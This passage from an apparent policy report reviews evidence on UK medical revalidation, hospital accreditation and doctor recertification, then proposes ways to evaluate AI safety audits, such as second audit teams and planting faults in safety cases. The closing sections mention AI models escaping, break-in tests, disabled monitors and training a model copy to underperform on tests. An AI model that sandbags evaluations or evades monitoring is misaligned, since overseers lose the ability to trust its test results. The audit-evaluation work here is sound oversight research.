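Instead of taking an exam, each doctor keeps a portfolio of evidence and discusses it once a year with an appraiser, usually another doctor. The doctor records further training every year and discusses serious incidents and complaints as they arise. At least once every five years, the doctor must also show some work on improving the quality of care and collect feedback from colleagues and patients.

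Every organisation that employs or contracts with doctors appoints a senior doctor, often its medical director, as its "responsible officer". Usually once every five years, this officer reviews each doctor's appraisals and other information the organisation has, such as complaints. The officer can recommend that the GMC revalidate the doctor, recommend that it defer the decision because evidence is missing or a local investigation is under way, or report that the doctor has not engaged with the process. The GMC makes the final decision. Doctors keep their licence during a deferral but can lose it if they don't engage.

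About 235,000 doctors were subject to the scheme in November 2017, according to *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (Archer, Cameron and colleagues, 2018). By then the GMC had revalidated 184,101 doctors and deferred more than 44,000 decisions, nearly all for missing evidence. It had also withdrawn the licences of 3,840 doctors for failing to engage with the scheme, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were bad at their jobs. *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* (Walshe, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) explains that a responsible officer can't use revalidation to recommend against a doctor for poor performance, and has to refer the doctor to the GMC's separate "fitness to practise" procedures instead.

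### Bristol, Shipman and a rejected plan

Before 2012, the GMC did not oversee doctors after registering them unless someone complained about or referred them. The National Health Service (NHS) had required appraisals since 2003, but in 2010 only 64 per cent of consultants (senior hospital doctors) in England were having one each year.

Two scandals had discredited this system long before it ended. Children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and a public inquiry examined the hospital's record from 1984 to 1995. In 1998, police arrested Harold Shipman, a GP who had murdered many of his patients. In 1999, the GMC voted to make doctors prove their competence periodically.

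The first plan for revalidation relied on completed paperwork from five years of annual reviews by other doctors, so a doctor could have had a full set of forms without anyone having judged the work behind them. Dame Janet Smith, who chaired the Shipman inquiry, rejected the plan because it lacked the necessary standards and objectivity, according to *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license* (Coomber, Charlton and colleagues, 2012).

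The final scheme still relies on annual appraisals over five years. The GMC added a framework of professional standards, fixed categories of evidence and a named officer who must make a recommendation. These additions answer part of Smith's criticism, but appraisers still interpret the requirements differently. One GP told Archer and colleagues that "they change the goalposts", after learning only at appraisal that a development plan needed four items and that three-quarters of it had to be clinical.

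### Could the scheme have caught Shipman?

A psychiatrist who answered one of their surveys thought Shipman "would have ticked all the boxes and sailed through the process". Some of the people closest to the scheme agreed. *The Evolving Purposes of Medical Revalidation in the United Kingdom* (Tazzyman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) quotes a policymaker who said in 2011 that the scheme's designers had always hoped it would recognise another Shipman early, but that it never would.

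Revalidation would probably not have caught Shipman. The doctor collects most of the evidence, and one who was murdering patients would leave out any sign of it. Patient feedback comes only from living patients. None of the required categories of evidence compares the death rate among a doctor's patients with the rates for similar doctors, which might have exposed him.

A dishonest doctor may also be able to choose a lenient appraiser. In a 2015 survey, 36 per cent of appraised doctors had picked their own appraiser. The share ranged from about 8 per cent in Scotland, which normally assigns appraisers, to 90 per cent in Wales. One GP predicted that the "real sharks and cowboys" would choose a colleague who didn't challenge them.

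Some employers may also have chosen responsible officers for their leniency. An interviewee in *The implementation of medical revalidation* (Tazzyman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) described locum agencies, which supply temporary doctors, hiring outside responsible officers and replacing those who proved too rigorous. This is one person's account, but the agencies had the same incentive as Gujarat's factories.

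Doctors who are ill, or whose skills have slipped, are a more reasonable test of the scheme than Shipman, since few routine checks would stop a determined murderer. Archer and colleagues found that appraisers identified some problems, particularly with doctors' health and workplaces, and that the appraisal itself resolved many of them.

### What doctors said they changed

The largest evaluation was UMbRELLA, a three-year study that Archer and colleagues carried out for the GMC. They analysed the GMC's records on nearly 281,000 doctors and ran eight surveys with more than 85,000 participants. They also recorded 44 appraisals, interviewed 156 doctors and patient representatives, and read 24 doctors' portfolios.

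The clearest effect of revalidation was that more doctors had appraisals. In the 2015 survey of 26,171 doctors, 90 per cent had been appraised at some point, and nearly 95 per cent of those had been appraised in the previous year. The share of consultants in England appraised each year rose from 64 per cent in 2010 to 88 per cent in 2015/16. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, but the threat to doctors' licences plausibly explains most of it.

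Coverage was weakest for doctors who moved between workplaces. About 30 per cent of locums said they had never had an appraisal, compared with 2 per cent of GPs. This is a serious gap, because a hospital knows less about a locum who works there for a week than about its permanent staff.

The GMC was also more likely to defer some groups of doctors. After adjusting for other characteristics, Archer and colleagues found that the odds of deferral were twice as high for doctors under 30 as for those in their forties, and about 1.7 times as high for Black doctors as for white doctors. Some deferrals have innocent causes, such as parental leave or a change in the date a trainee qualifies. Archer and colleagues thought the ethnic differences needed more investigation.

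About 42 per cent of the doctors who answered the question said they had changed their clinical practice, professional behaviour or learning after their latest appraisal. Most changes concerned knowledge and training, but some were more specific, such as an orthopaedic surgeon's change to a technique, which reduced patients' blood loss. The other 58 per cent said they had changed nothing, mainly because they hadn't identified any necessary changes.

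This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 16 per cent of the doctors who received the survey completed it, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016). If none of the others had changed anything, the share would be about 6 per cent of all the doctors who received it. The question was also about appraisal, which many doctors had before revalidation, so nobody knows how many would have made the same changes without the new scheme.

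About 32 per cent of doctors thought revalidation had improved appraisal, 30 per cent thought it had made appraisal worse, and the rest thought it had done neither. Fewer than a third disagreed with the statement that revalidation "will not improve the standards of doctors' practice".

A smaller London study, *Quality and impact of appraisal for revalidation* (Griffin, Furmedge and colleagues, 2015), found more enthusiasm. It drew on interviews in 2013 with 28 of London's 140 responsible officers, who must go through revalidation themselves, and on responses from 17 of their 24 appraisers. NHS England had matched each officer with an appraiser from another workplace who had no conflict of interest. Many officers found the questions more searching than in earlier appraisals. Before this, one officer had always been appraised by a friend who was also the medical director and a head of department,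 which made it hard to raise safety problems in that department. But four officers thought that an appraiser from a different specialty couldn't properly judge their clinical work.

The interviewees were volunteers with senior jobs in the scheme, and they hadn't yet made any recommendations about other doctors. Their interviews are better evidence for using outside appraisers than for revalidation as a whole.

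### Did it find poor doctors?

In the summer of 2015, Walshe and colleagues invited 595 responsible officers to complete a survey, and 374 did. About 34 per cent said that more cases of doctors causing concern had come to light since revalidation began, and 26 per cent said their organisation had referred more doctors to the GMC's fitness to practise procedures. Only 3 per cent reported a fall. (Archer and colleagues give 15.8 per cent instead of 34 for the first figure. They seem to have divided the 94 officers who reported an increase by all 595 invited, instead of by those who answered the question.)

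The GMC's records don't show the rise in referrals that many officers reported. Employers' referrals per 1,000 doctors increased between 2009 and 2012, when organisations were preparing for revalidation, and then returned to their pre-2009 level. Both accounts could be true if the increases were mostly at small organisations, or if officers were comparing 2015 with a much earlier year. Still, the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on officers' recollections alone. Archer and colleagues found no statistical evidence that referrals had fallen because employers were solving problems earlier.

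Revalidation changed how organisations worked. In the survey by Walshe and colleagues, 82 per cent of officers said it had changed how they conducted appraisals, and 46 per cent said it had changed their arrangements for dealing with doctors who caused concern. Officers also described better records and more follow-up. Better arrangements should make it easier to deal with a poor doctor, but the survey couldn't show how often organisations did so.

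The most worrying result was that 28 per cent of responsible officers had recommended a doctor for revalidation while still having concerns. For example, an officer might have heard worrying things from colleagues about a doctor who had a complete portfolio and was not under formal investigation. The rules offered no obvious option for such a doctor. Some officers seem to have deferred their recommendation, although this went against the GMC's guidance. A patient who learned that a doctor had passed could not tell whether the officer had doubts.

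### Finding poor doctors while improving the rest

The same appraisal has to serve revalidation's two main aims, which are to deal with poorly performing doctors and to help all doctors improve. These aims can conflict. For example, a surgeon who has noticed that more of her patients are getting infections should tell her appraiser if she wants help, but she may prefer to discuss a safer subject if she fears for her licence.

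Tazzyman and colleagues studied this conflict through 71 interviews with 60 policymakers and senior leaders, held in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Before the scheme began, most interviewees worried that the two aims were incompatible. By 2013, many more thought both were necessary, and in 2015 some thought each supported the other. One argued that the rules more or less forced appraisers and doctors to have a better conversation. But another said in 2015 that doctors were possibly "sanitizing their reflections" to get through.

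The change in opinion is hard to interpret. Eleven people took part twice and nobody took part in all three rounds, so some of the change may reflect who held the relevant jobs each year. The interviewees had helped to design or introduce the scheme, so they may have been more inclined than ordinary doctors to think it was working.

In their other paper, Tazzyman and colleagues analysed the same interviews using normalisation process theory, a way of studying how a new practice becomes routine by asking whether people understand it, commit to it, do the work it requires and evaluate the results. Acceptance of revalidation had grown, but most organisations hadn't formally evaluated what it was achieving. Some interviewees thought that doctors were quickly learning the minimum they needed for a portfolio.

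Many of the doctors in the UMbRELLA study called revalidation a "tick-box exercise". Archer and colleagues noted that some appraisal software had dashboards, traffic lights and boxes for doctors to tick. They also found that doctors and patient organisations still didn't agree on what revalidation was for. Differences between appraisers matter little if the aim is to help each doctor develop, but much more if it is to assure the public that every doctor who passes has met the same minimum standard.

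### Did revalidation drive doctors out?

After revalidation began, doctors gave up their licences at about three and a half times the earlier annual rate. In roughly three years before the launch, 7,994 did so, compared with 33,148 in the three and a half years after. Many may have stopped treating patients long before giving up their licences, so these figures don't measure how many working doctors left.

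In *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?*, Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2019) instead used hospital records to follow 19,334 consultants who were treating patients in English NHS hospitals in 2008/09. They counted a consultant as leaving when he or she stopped taking charge of patients there. About 18 per cent left during the study.

Consultants waiting for their first revalidation left at 2.33 times the rate before the scheme, and those who had passed left at 1.85 times the earlier rate. These figures allow for age, specialty and other characteristics. If 20 in every 1,000 consultants left each year before the scheme, about 47 would now leave while waiting and 37 after passing.

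In 2012 the government was also reorganising the NHS in England, and it had lowered the limit on tax-favoured pension savings, which gave well-paid consultants a reason to retire. Gutacker and colleagues therefore assumed that outside influences like these explained all of the higher rate of leaving among doctors who had passed, and that revalidation explained the additional increase among those still waiting. On that assumption, revalidation raised the rate of leaving by about a quarter (2.33 divided by 1.85 is 1.26).

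The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A consultant who already planned to retire in 2014 had little reason to complete a revalidation due that year, so the consultants who passed may have been those who intended to stay anyway, which would make the effect look too large. But if some consultants passed and then left because they didn't want another five years of paperwork, the true effect would be larger than a quarter.

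Even with a reliable estimate, we wouldn't know whether the departures were good for patients, because the doctors who left may have been dangerous or may have been good doctors tired of the paperwork. Gutacker and colleagues tried to find out by comparing deaths within 30 days of admission among patients of consultants who left and patients of consultants who stayed, before and after the launch. They made four comparisons, one each for emergency and planned admissions in medicine and in surgery.

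None of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant change after the researchers adjusted for making several comparisons. They concluded that there was no evidence that the consultants who left had provided worse care, but the results were too imprecise to rule it out. Among emergency medical patients, the estimated death rate for consultants who left rose by about 1.1 percentage points relative to those who stayed, with a margin of error running from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.9. Death rates are also a crude measure of a consultant's work, particularly in specialties where few patients die.

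### What the results can mean

The GMC introduced revalidation throughout the UK within a few years, so there was no comparison group of similar doctors outside the scheme. It gave doctors different dates for their first revalidation, which helped Gutacker and colleagues, but it didn't necessarily assign those dates at random. Much of the remaining evidence comes from doctors who had to pass or officials who ran the scheme. Julian Archer and Kieran Walshe both worked on five of the studies: UMbRELLA, the survey of responsible officers, both papers by Tazzyman, and the hospital study. These studies are often critical, but because their teams overlapped, they provide less independent confirmation than five studies by separate teams would.

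Even with better data, most of the obvious measures could have a favourable or an unfavourable explanation.

| Result | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More doctors cause concern | Employers notice problems they used to miss | Employers have become nervous and report trivial problems |
| Employers refer fewer doctors to the GMC | They solve problems earlier | Doctors have learned to hide their problems |
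| More doctors leave | Poor doctors are avoiding scrutiny | Good doctors have had enough of the paperwork |
| Most doctors pass | Most doctors are fit to practise | Officers pass doctors they have doubts about |
| A doctor changes nothing after an appraisal | The doctor's work was already good | The appraisal was a formality |

The cost is uncertain too. Walshe and colleagues cite a Department of Health estimate of £97 million a year, or about £410 for each licensed doctor. In the UMbRELLA survey, doctors said they spent an average of 26.4 hours preparing for and attending their latest appraisal. If all 235,000 doctors took that long, they would spend about 6.2 million hours a year, and £97 million would cover less than £16 for each hour. The estimate therefore presumably leaves out much of that time, perhaps because many doctors would have had an appraisal anyway. None of these evaluations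 put a value on the benefits, so they don't establish whether the scheme is worth the money.

### What patients knew

The GMC wanted revalidation to give patients "extra confidence" that someone was regularly checking their doctor. Evaluators hardly tested whether it did. Only one of UMbRELLA's eight surveys was addressed to patients' representatives, and it got 19 responses. Archer and colleagues also interviewed 20 lay representatives, but people who already have a role in the scheme can't show whether an ordinary patient has heard of it. UMbRELLA asked whether patients were taking an effective part in revalidation, not whether it had made them trust doctors more.

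Sir Keith Pearson reviewed the scheme for the GMC during 2016. He chaired the council's advisory board on revalidation, so he knew the subject well but wasn't a complete outsider. He collected views from people and organisations involved in the scheme and examined existing research, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation requirements need greater clarity*. He was positive overall and said revalidation had already brought significant benefits, including regular appraisal. He also found that some doctors considered it unnecessarily burdensome, and that checks could still be lax for doctors working outside "managed environments", as National Health Executive reported.

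When the GMC commissioned the review, Pearson thought the main purpose of revalidation was to assure patients about the quality and safety of doctors. He still thought so afterwards, according to his article *I hear and share doctors concerns about revalidation* (2017). One of his recommendations was to make the public more aware of the scheme, as UKPHR's *Revalidation and the Pearson Review* notes. This suggests that many patients didn't know about revalidation, so it can't have reassured them, though it could still have made their care safer.

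Patients contribute to the scheme mainly by giving feedback, which a doctor must collect only once every five years. According to Healthwatch England's *Our response to General Medical Council’s report on doctors revalidation checks* (2017), Pearson found that doctors weren't getting enough feedback and that patients feared their care might suffer if they were critical. Patient organisations also told Archer and colleagues about a fear of retribution.

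Doctors can influence the feedback too. Before the launch, Coomber and colleagues asked GPs who worked in prisons and other secure places to try out the proposed portfolio. Of the 50 who agreed to take part, 20 submitted one. Many expected trouble with the patient survey, partly because there was nobody else to hand out the forms. One GP pointed out that a doctor who handed them out personally could choose the patients and intercept bad reviews.

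In July 2017, the GMC published a plan to make revalidation "more positive and meaningful" for patients as well as doctors, according to MDDUS's *Action plan to improve revalidation* (2017). In May 2018, after the UMbRELLA report, it revised its guidance. MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* (2018) reported that the new version explained how doctors should balance the quality and quantity of their evidence but set no minimum or maximum amount. This may have spared some doctors unnecessary paperwork, but patients probably would not have noticed the change.

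## How are similar schemes evaluated, and how could AI audits be?

The evaluation of revalidation for British doctors had no comparison group of similar doctors outside the scheme. Researchers studying other schemes did have comparison groups. In the United States, some doctors were exempt from recertification because they were certified before 1990, and in South Africa researchers randomly chose which hospitals would enter an accreditation programme first. The better studies mostly found that such schemes made organisations follow the schemes' own standards more closely, or made staff more careful for a while, but had little measurable lasting effect on patients.

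Similar methods could test AI audits. The most useful would probably be to plant faults in a safety case, with the developer's consent, and count how many the auditor finds.

Evaluations of such schemes often confuse four questions:

- **Was the scheme carried out?** For an AI audit, this means that the auditors got the access they were promised and finished the work.
- **Did behaviour change?** A developer might replace a weak test or start investigating alerts it used to ignore.
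- **Did outcomes improve?** Fewer models would escape or do serious harm.
- **Did trust become better placed?** People would grow more confident in sound safety cases and less confident in unsound ones.

A developer could give its auditors everything they asked for and change nothing, or make many changes that don't affect the danger its AI systems pose.

### Hospitals chosen by lot

An outside body accredits a hospital by scoring it against published standards and certifying it if the score is high enough. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) describes the strongest test of whether this helps, a randomised trial in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. The researchers randomly selected 20 public hospitals. Ten entered the programme of a nonprofit accreditor, COHSASA, and the other ten waited about two years. One hospital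 dropped out of the programme midway, so the researchers removed a similar one from the waiting group.

COHSASA scored every hospital on about 6,000 criteria. It told the hospitals in the programme where they fell short and helped them improve, while the waiting hospitals got neither results nor help. A separate team measured eight indicators of quality, such as whether staff could find patients' records, whether wards labelled medicines correctly and whether there was soap and water.

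Average compliance with the most critical criteria rose from 38 to 76 per cent in the programme's hospitals and from 37 to 38 per cent in the waiting hospitals. Compliance with the full set of standards rose from 48 to 78 per cent in the programme and stayed at 43 per cent in the waiting group, according to Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*. Yet the separate team found little or no effect on seven of its eight indicators, the exception being nurses' opinion of the care.

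Meeting the standards may have done little for patients, or the trial may have missed a real benefit. The separate team took its first measurements at the programme hospitals about ten months after COHSASA's first survey, so the baseline included any early improvement. It measured again only eight months later, and just one of the nine hospitals earned accreditation during the study. The researchers had also calculated how many hospitals they needed to detect a large rise in compliance rather than a small change in the quality of care.

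The trial didn't show whether patients lived longer. The researchers had planned to compare newborn deaths but dropped the comparison because hospitals recorded them so differently.

The evidence on compliance also has a weakness, because COHSASA's staff or contractors scored the hospitals on COHSASA's standards, and it isn't clear whether they knew which hospitals were in the programme. COHSASA's chief executive, Stuart Whittaker, chaired the trial's steering committee and co-wrote a commentary blaming the disappointing indicators on how the researchers had collected the data. The timing suggests he was at least partly right. But if an AI auditor reported that developers' scores on its own checklist had doubled, that would be no stronger evidence than COHSASA's.

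### The week the inspectors came

The Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, inspects hospitals without warning. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Since the hospitals didn't choose the inspection dates, the two groups of patients should have been similar, and they were on the characteristics measured.

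Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for small differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (margin of error 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. The researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent.

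Barnett and colleagues reported that the rate went back up when the inspectors left. They couldn't identify what staff had done differently, because infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*, deaths after cardiac arrest and other measures of safety didn't change significantly. The study also can't show whether accreditation helps during the rest of the year, since every hospital in it went through the same inspections.

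An AI developer's staff might also be more careful while evaluators are on site. Someone could test this by sending evaluators in randomly chosen weeks and checking the logs to see whether staff investigated alerts faster in those weeks than in others. If they were much faster during visits, a favourable report would reflect better practice than usual. Embedding evaluators permanently may make the extra care last, but it would leave no weeks without evaluators for comparison.

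### Doctors who just missed the new rule

The American Board of Internal Medicine certified doctors for life until 1990, when it began requiring newly certified doctors to complete its Maintenance of Certification programme every ten years. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compares 956 general internists certified in 1991, who had to complete the programme in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who were exempt. Bradley Gray and his colleagues counted hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented.

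Among patients of the doctors who had to recertify, preventable admissions rose from 37.9 per 1,000 a year before the requirement to 61.8 afterwards. Among patients of the exempt doctors they rose from 37.0 to 61.4, perhaps because both groups of patients were getting older. Without this comparison group, recertification would have appeared to increase preventable admissions by 63 per cent. After adjustment, admissions grew by 0.1 per 1,000 more among patients of the doctors who had to recertify, with a margin of error from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Recertification therefore probably didn't change the rate by more than about 3 per cent.

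The cost of care grew by $167 less per patient each year under the doctors who recertified, a saving of about 2.5 per cent. They may have ordered fewer useless tests, but the figures can't show whether they also cut some useful care. (Gray works for the board that runs the programme, according to MDedge's *Studies*, a news report on the research.)

Hayes, Jackson and colleagues published a smaller comparison in the same issue of *JAMA*, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. It covered 105 internists at four medical centres for American veterans, of whom 71 had certificates that expired and 34 had certificates for life. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of good care, such as controlling diabetic patients' blood pressure or prescribing aspirin after a heart attack.

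With so few doctors, though, some of the results were very imprecise. Patients in the two groups had about equal odds of getting a beta-blocker after a heart attack, but the margin of error ran from 43 per cent lower odds in one group than in the other to 90 per cent higher. Hayes and colleagues also had only one year of data, so they couldn't compare changes over time as Gray did.

Many other studies compare doctors who kept up their certification with those who didn't. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, for example, covers 1,260 internists 20 years after they first qualified for the certificate. Such comparisons can't isolate the programme's effect, because diligent doctors may be more likely both to recertify and to give good care. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies,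 of which 16 linked the programme to better results, 14 found no link and three linked it to worse ones. Most of these studies could have measured the doctors' performance correctly but misjudged the programme's effect.

European regulators are in a similar position. In *Certified … now what?*, a report on a 2017 symposium, Sehlbach, Balzan and colleagues (2018) found no convincing evidence that compulsory or voluntary recertification improves patients' health. They thought regulators were relying on "belief systems of perceived best practice".

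### Weaker comparisons of hospitals

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* tracked accredited hospitals and a comparison group over time. It found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers doubted that this was only because accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, since deaths from heart attacks, which are serious everywhere, rose too.

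When inspectors began checking what English hospitals were doing about MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, there was no comparison group, so Flodgren and colleagues could only compare infections with the earlier trend. Three months after the inspections, there were about 100 fewer cases a quarter than expected, but the margin of error included a small increase. After two years, there were about 70 more than expected, with an even wider margin. Infections had been falling before the inspections, and the inspections didn't speed up the fall.

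Flodgren and colleagues reviewed research up to June 2015 and found only this study and the South African trial good enough to include. They rated the certainty of the evidence from both as very low.

Another study looked at 4.2 million older patients at 4,400 American hospitals, about three-quarters of which were accredited. State inspectors reviewed the rest, so the study compared two types of inspection rather than inspection with none. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The death rate for surgical patients was 2.4 per cent in both groups. Patients gave the state-inspected hospitals slightly better ratings.

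In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objected that 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, which made them very different from the accredited hospitals. He also wanted researchers to concentrate on the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable if they name those outcomes beforehand, because an accreditor who picks them after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks good.

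Chance can make one accreditor look better than another. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with those accredited by its rival, DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in The Joint Commission's favour. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one should look significant even if the accreditors are equally good.

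Reviews that include weaker studies tend to be more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. Some of the 15 compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. A well-run hospital will probably do better both at meeting standards and at keeping patients alive, even without accreditation.

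Few evaluations examine which activities a scheme displaces. Neither study in Flodgren's review reported costs or harmful side effects. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* cites evidence that accreditation gave medical students and trainees fewer chances to learn and more non-medical work. An evaluation of AI audits should record how many hours the developer's safety engineers spend answering auditors instead of fixing problems.

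### What nurses reported

British nurses and midwives have had to revalidate every three years since April 2016. The regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, paid for Ipsos' *Evaluation of revalidation for nurses and midwives*, which covers the first three years. It combined the council's records, interviews and an online survey that was meant to follow the same people over time. The survey got 35,981 responses in the first year, 11,242 in the second and 5,298 in the third. If nurses who disliked revalidation stopped answering sooner, the later results would look too favourable.

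The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the council, noted that the final evaluation found revalidation had progressed as intended. Independent Nurse's *Revalidation has a positive effect on nursing attitudes and behaviour* describes an earlier report from the same evaluation, which said that nurses' behaviour might be changing, though not in every area revalidation covers, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the "perceived burden". But surveys and interviews with nurses can't show whether patients were safer, and because every nurse had to revalidate, there was again no comparison group.

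The council's own figures still mostly show whether the scheme is being carried out. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Record revalidation rate as NMC begins review* (2025) reports that a record 94.4 per cent of those due for renewal had revalidated in the past year. It says that high rates mean more professionals with the right knowledge and skills, but the rate doesn't show that they gained any. More usefully, the council disclosed for the first time that it had selected 2,213 people for a check of their evidence, fewer than 1 per cent of those who revalidated. Of those selected, 2,181 passed. The council didn't say whether the other 32 had submitted false evidence or had retired, which someone judging the scheme would most want to know.

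The Nursing and Midwifery Council is reviewing revalidation. It has postponed its public consultation by at least six months to consider feedback and the recommendations of independent inquiries, according to its *Future standards*.

### Why counting incidents won't be enough

Evaluators could count serious incidents at audited developers, but a record with no incidents would only set an upper limit on the risk, as with the model that failed all 300 break-in attempts. Suppose five audited developers had no serious incidents over four years, which makes 20 developer-years. If the years are independent, the upper limit is about 14 per cent a year for each developer at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

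The five developers would need about 60 years without an incident to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, and by then the models and the audits would be very different from those at the start.

Comparing audited developers with unaudited ones wouldn't help much. Even if audits halved the yearly risk of an incident from 10 to 5 per cent, evaluators who followed each group for 20 developer-years would see fewer incidents in the audited group only about 61 per cent of the time. They would see a tie about 21 per cent of the time and more incidents in the audited group about 17 per cent of the time. Evaluators would need roughly 430 developer-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance.

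Evaluators could try introducing AI audits in a random order. Researchers in Malawi used this approach to study whether hospitals' audits of their own work improved care for mothers and newborns. *Standards-based audit to improve quality of maternal and newborn care* calls it a stepped-wedge trial. Every participant eventually gets the audit, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The design is fair to developers and could show whether audits change common behaviour, such as how often staff skip a required test, but catastrophes are too rare for it to show whether audits prevent them.

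Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly people look for incidents. Anthropic found its January intrusion while preparing transcripts for METR, so a good audit may raise the number of known incidents in its first year. If a regulator penalized auditors for that rise, it would give them an incentive to search less thoroughly.

### Learning more from each incident

An evaluator can learn more by comparing each incident with what the auditor wrote beforehand. The evaluator would check whether the audit covered the system that failed, whether it mentioned the weakness, and whether the evidence available at the time revealed it. An auditor who never saw the system needs better access, while one who saw the evidence and missed the problem may need replacing.

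Hindsight makes these questions hard to answer fairly, because a vague warning looks prophetic once something has gone wrong. One remedy is to ask auditors for probabilities of specific, fairly common events, such as a monitor being out of action for more than a day in the next three months. If an auditor gives 200 such events a 10 per cent chance each, about 20 should happen. If the events are independent, the number should fall between 12 and 28 about 95 per cent of the time, so if 45 happen, the auditor was too optimistic.

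Auditors can't do this for catastrophes, and an auditor who forecasts minor faults well may still misjudge a major one. But if auditors are badly wrong about how often monitors fail, readers have good reason to doubt their opinion of anything that depends on those monitors.

### Sending in a second team

A second team could repeat a random sample of audits without seeing the first team's conclusions, like the back-checks in Gujarat. This would test the auditors within weeks instead of decades. Comparing only the final verdicts could overstate the auditors' reliability, because teams that pass most safety cases will often agree by chance. If each team passed 90 per cent of cases at random, they would agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 for two passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two refusals).

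Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the teams agree on 91 per cent of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between the 82 per cent expected by chance and perfect agreement.

The evaluators would learn more by comparing lists of faults. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults in a safety case and the second finds 15, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team has then found 80 per cent of the faults on the second team's list. If it found the same share of all the faults, there are about 25 (20 divided by 0.8). Together the teams have found 23, so about two remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many turn up in a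 second catch.

The estimate will be too low if some faults are obvious and others very hard to see, because both teams will find the obvious ones. A fault that neither team could find doesn't affect the calculation. A second team that uses different methods, or was trained outside the AI companies, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Planting faults

Evaluators could also plant a known number of faults. The developer would agree to this in advance, but the staff who deal with the auditor wouldn't know where the faults were. The auditor would know only that some audits contained planted faults. To avoid endangering anyone, the evaluators would work on a copy of the safety case and keep that copy from the managers who decide on releases.

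| Type of fault | How to plant it | How an auditor might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results | Delete the logs of two successful break-ins | Compare the logs with records of computing power |
| Wrong model | Label tests of an older version as tests of the current one | Check which version each log identifies |
| Scoring error | Change the scoring program so that it counts partial break-ins as failures | Rescore a sample by hand |
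| Bad reasoning | Remove an important assumption from the written argument | Compare the argument with the test specifications |
| Hidden ability | Train a copy of the model to underperform on tests | Fine-tune it or examine its internal workings |

A supervisor should choose which faults to plant, because a developer could choose easy-to-find ones to make a lenient auditor look good. The supervisor should also hold a sealed list of the planted faults, because otherwise a developer could claim that an embarrassing real fault was one of them.

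If the auditor finds 27 of 30 planted faults, its observed detection rate is 90 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 74 to 97 per cent. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples. If the auditor finds nine of ten, the observed rate is the same but the interval widens to about 60 to 98 per cent.

Thirty planted faults would easily distinguish the hypothetical strong auditor, who catches 80 per cent of unsound cases, from the weak one, who catches 20 per cent, if each caught planted faults at the same rate as unsound cases. The strong auditor would find about 24 and the weak one about six. The chance that the weak one would find 15 or more is about 1 in 4,000. Telling them apart by counting visible failures would take far longer.

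An auditor could find all 30 by objecting to everything, so the evaluators also need to count false alarms in the parts of the case they didn't change. They would have to investigate each objection to those parts, since the auditor would sometimes have found a real fault that nobody had noticed, and finding such faults may be the developer's best reason to take part.

### Faults nobody can plant

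The figure of 74 to 97 per cent applies only to faults of the kind planted. Evaluators can plant only faults they can think of, and the most dangerous flaw in a safety case may be one that nobody has thought of. If half of all serious faults are of that kind and an auditor never finds them, an auditor who catches 90 per cent of planted faults would catch only 45 per cent of real ones. Planting more faults would not show what share of real faults the auditor catches.

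Errors of judgement are also hard to plant. Evaluators can delete a log and know that it is missing, but if they weaken an assumption about how attackers behave, a competent auditor may sincerely think the new version is reasonable. They could plant only errors that several experts agree are errors, but these will tend to be easy to spot.

Planted faults also can't fully represent a dishonest developer. Senior managers who agree to a test won't normally threaten an engineer who talks or coach their staff to lie. A planted gap in the records may therefore be much easier to find than one that frightened people are working to hide. Evaluators could ask some employees to mislead the auditor as part of the test, but those employees would know they faced no consequences if caught.

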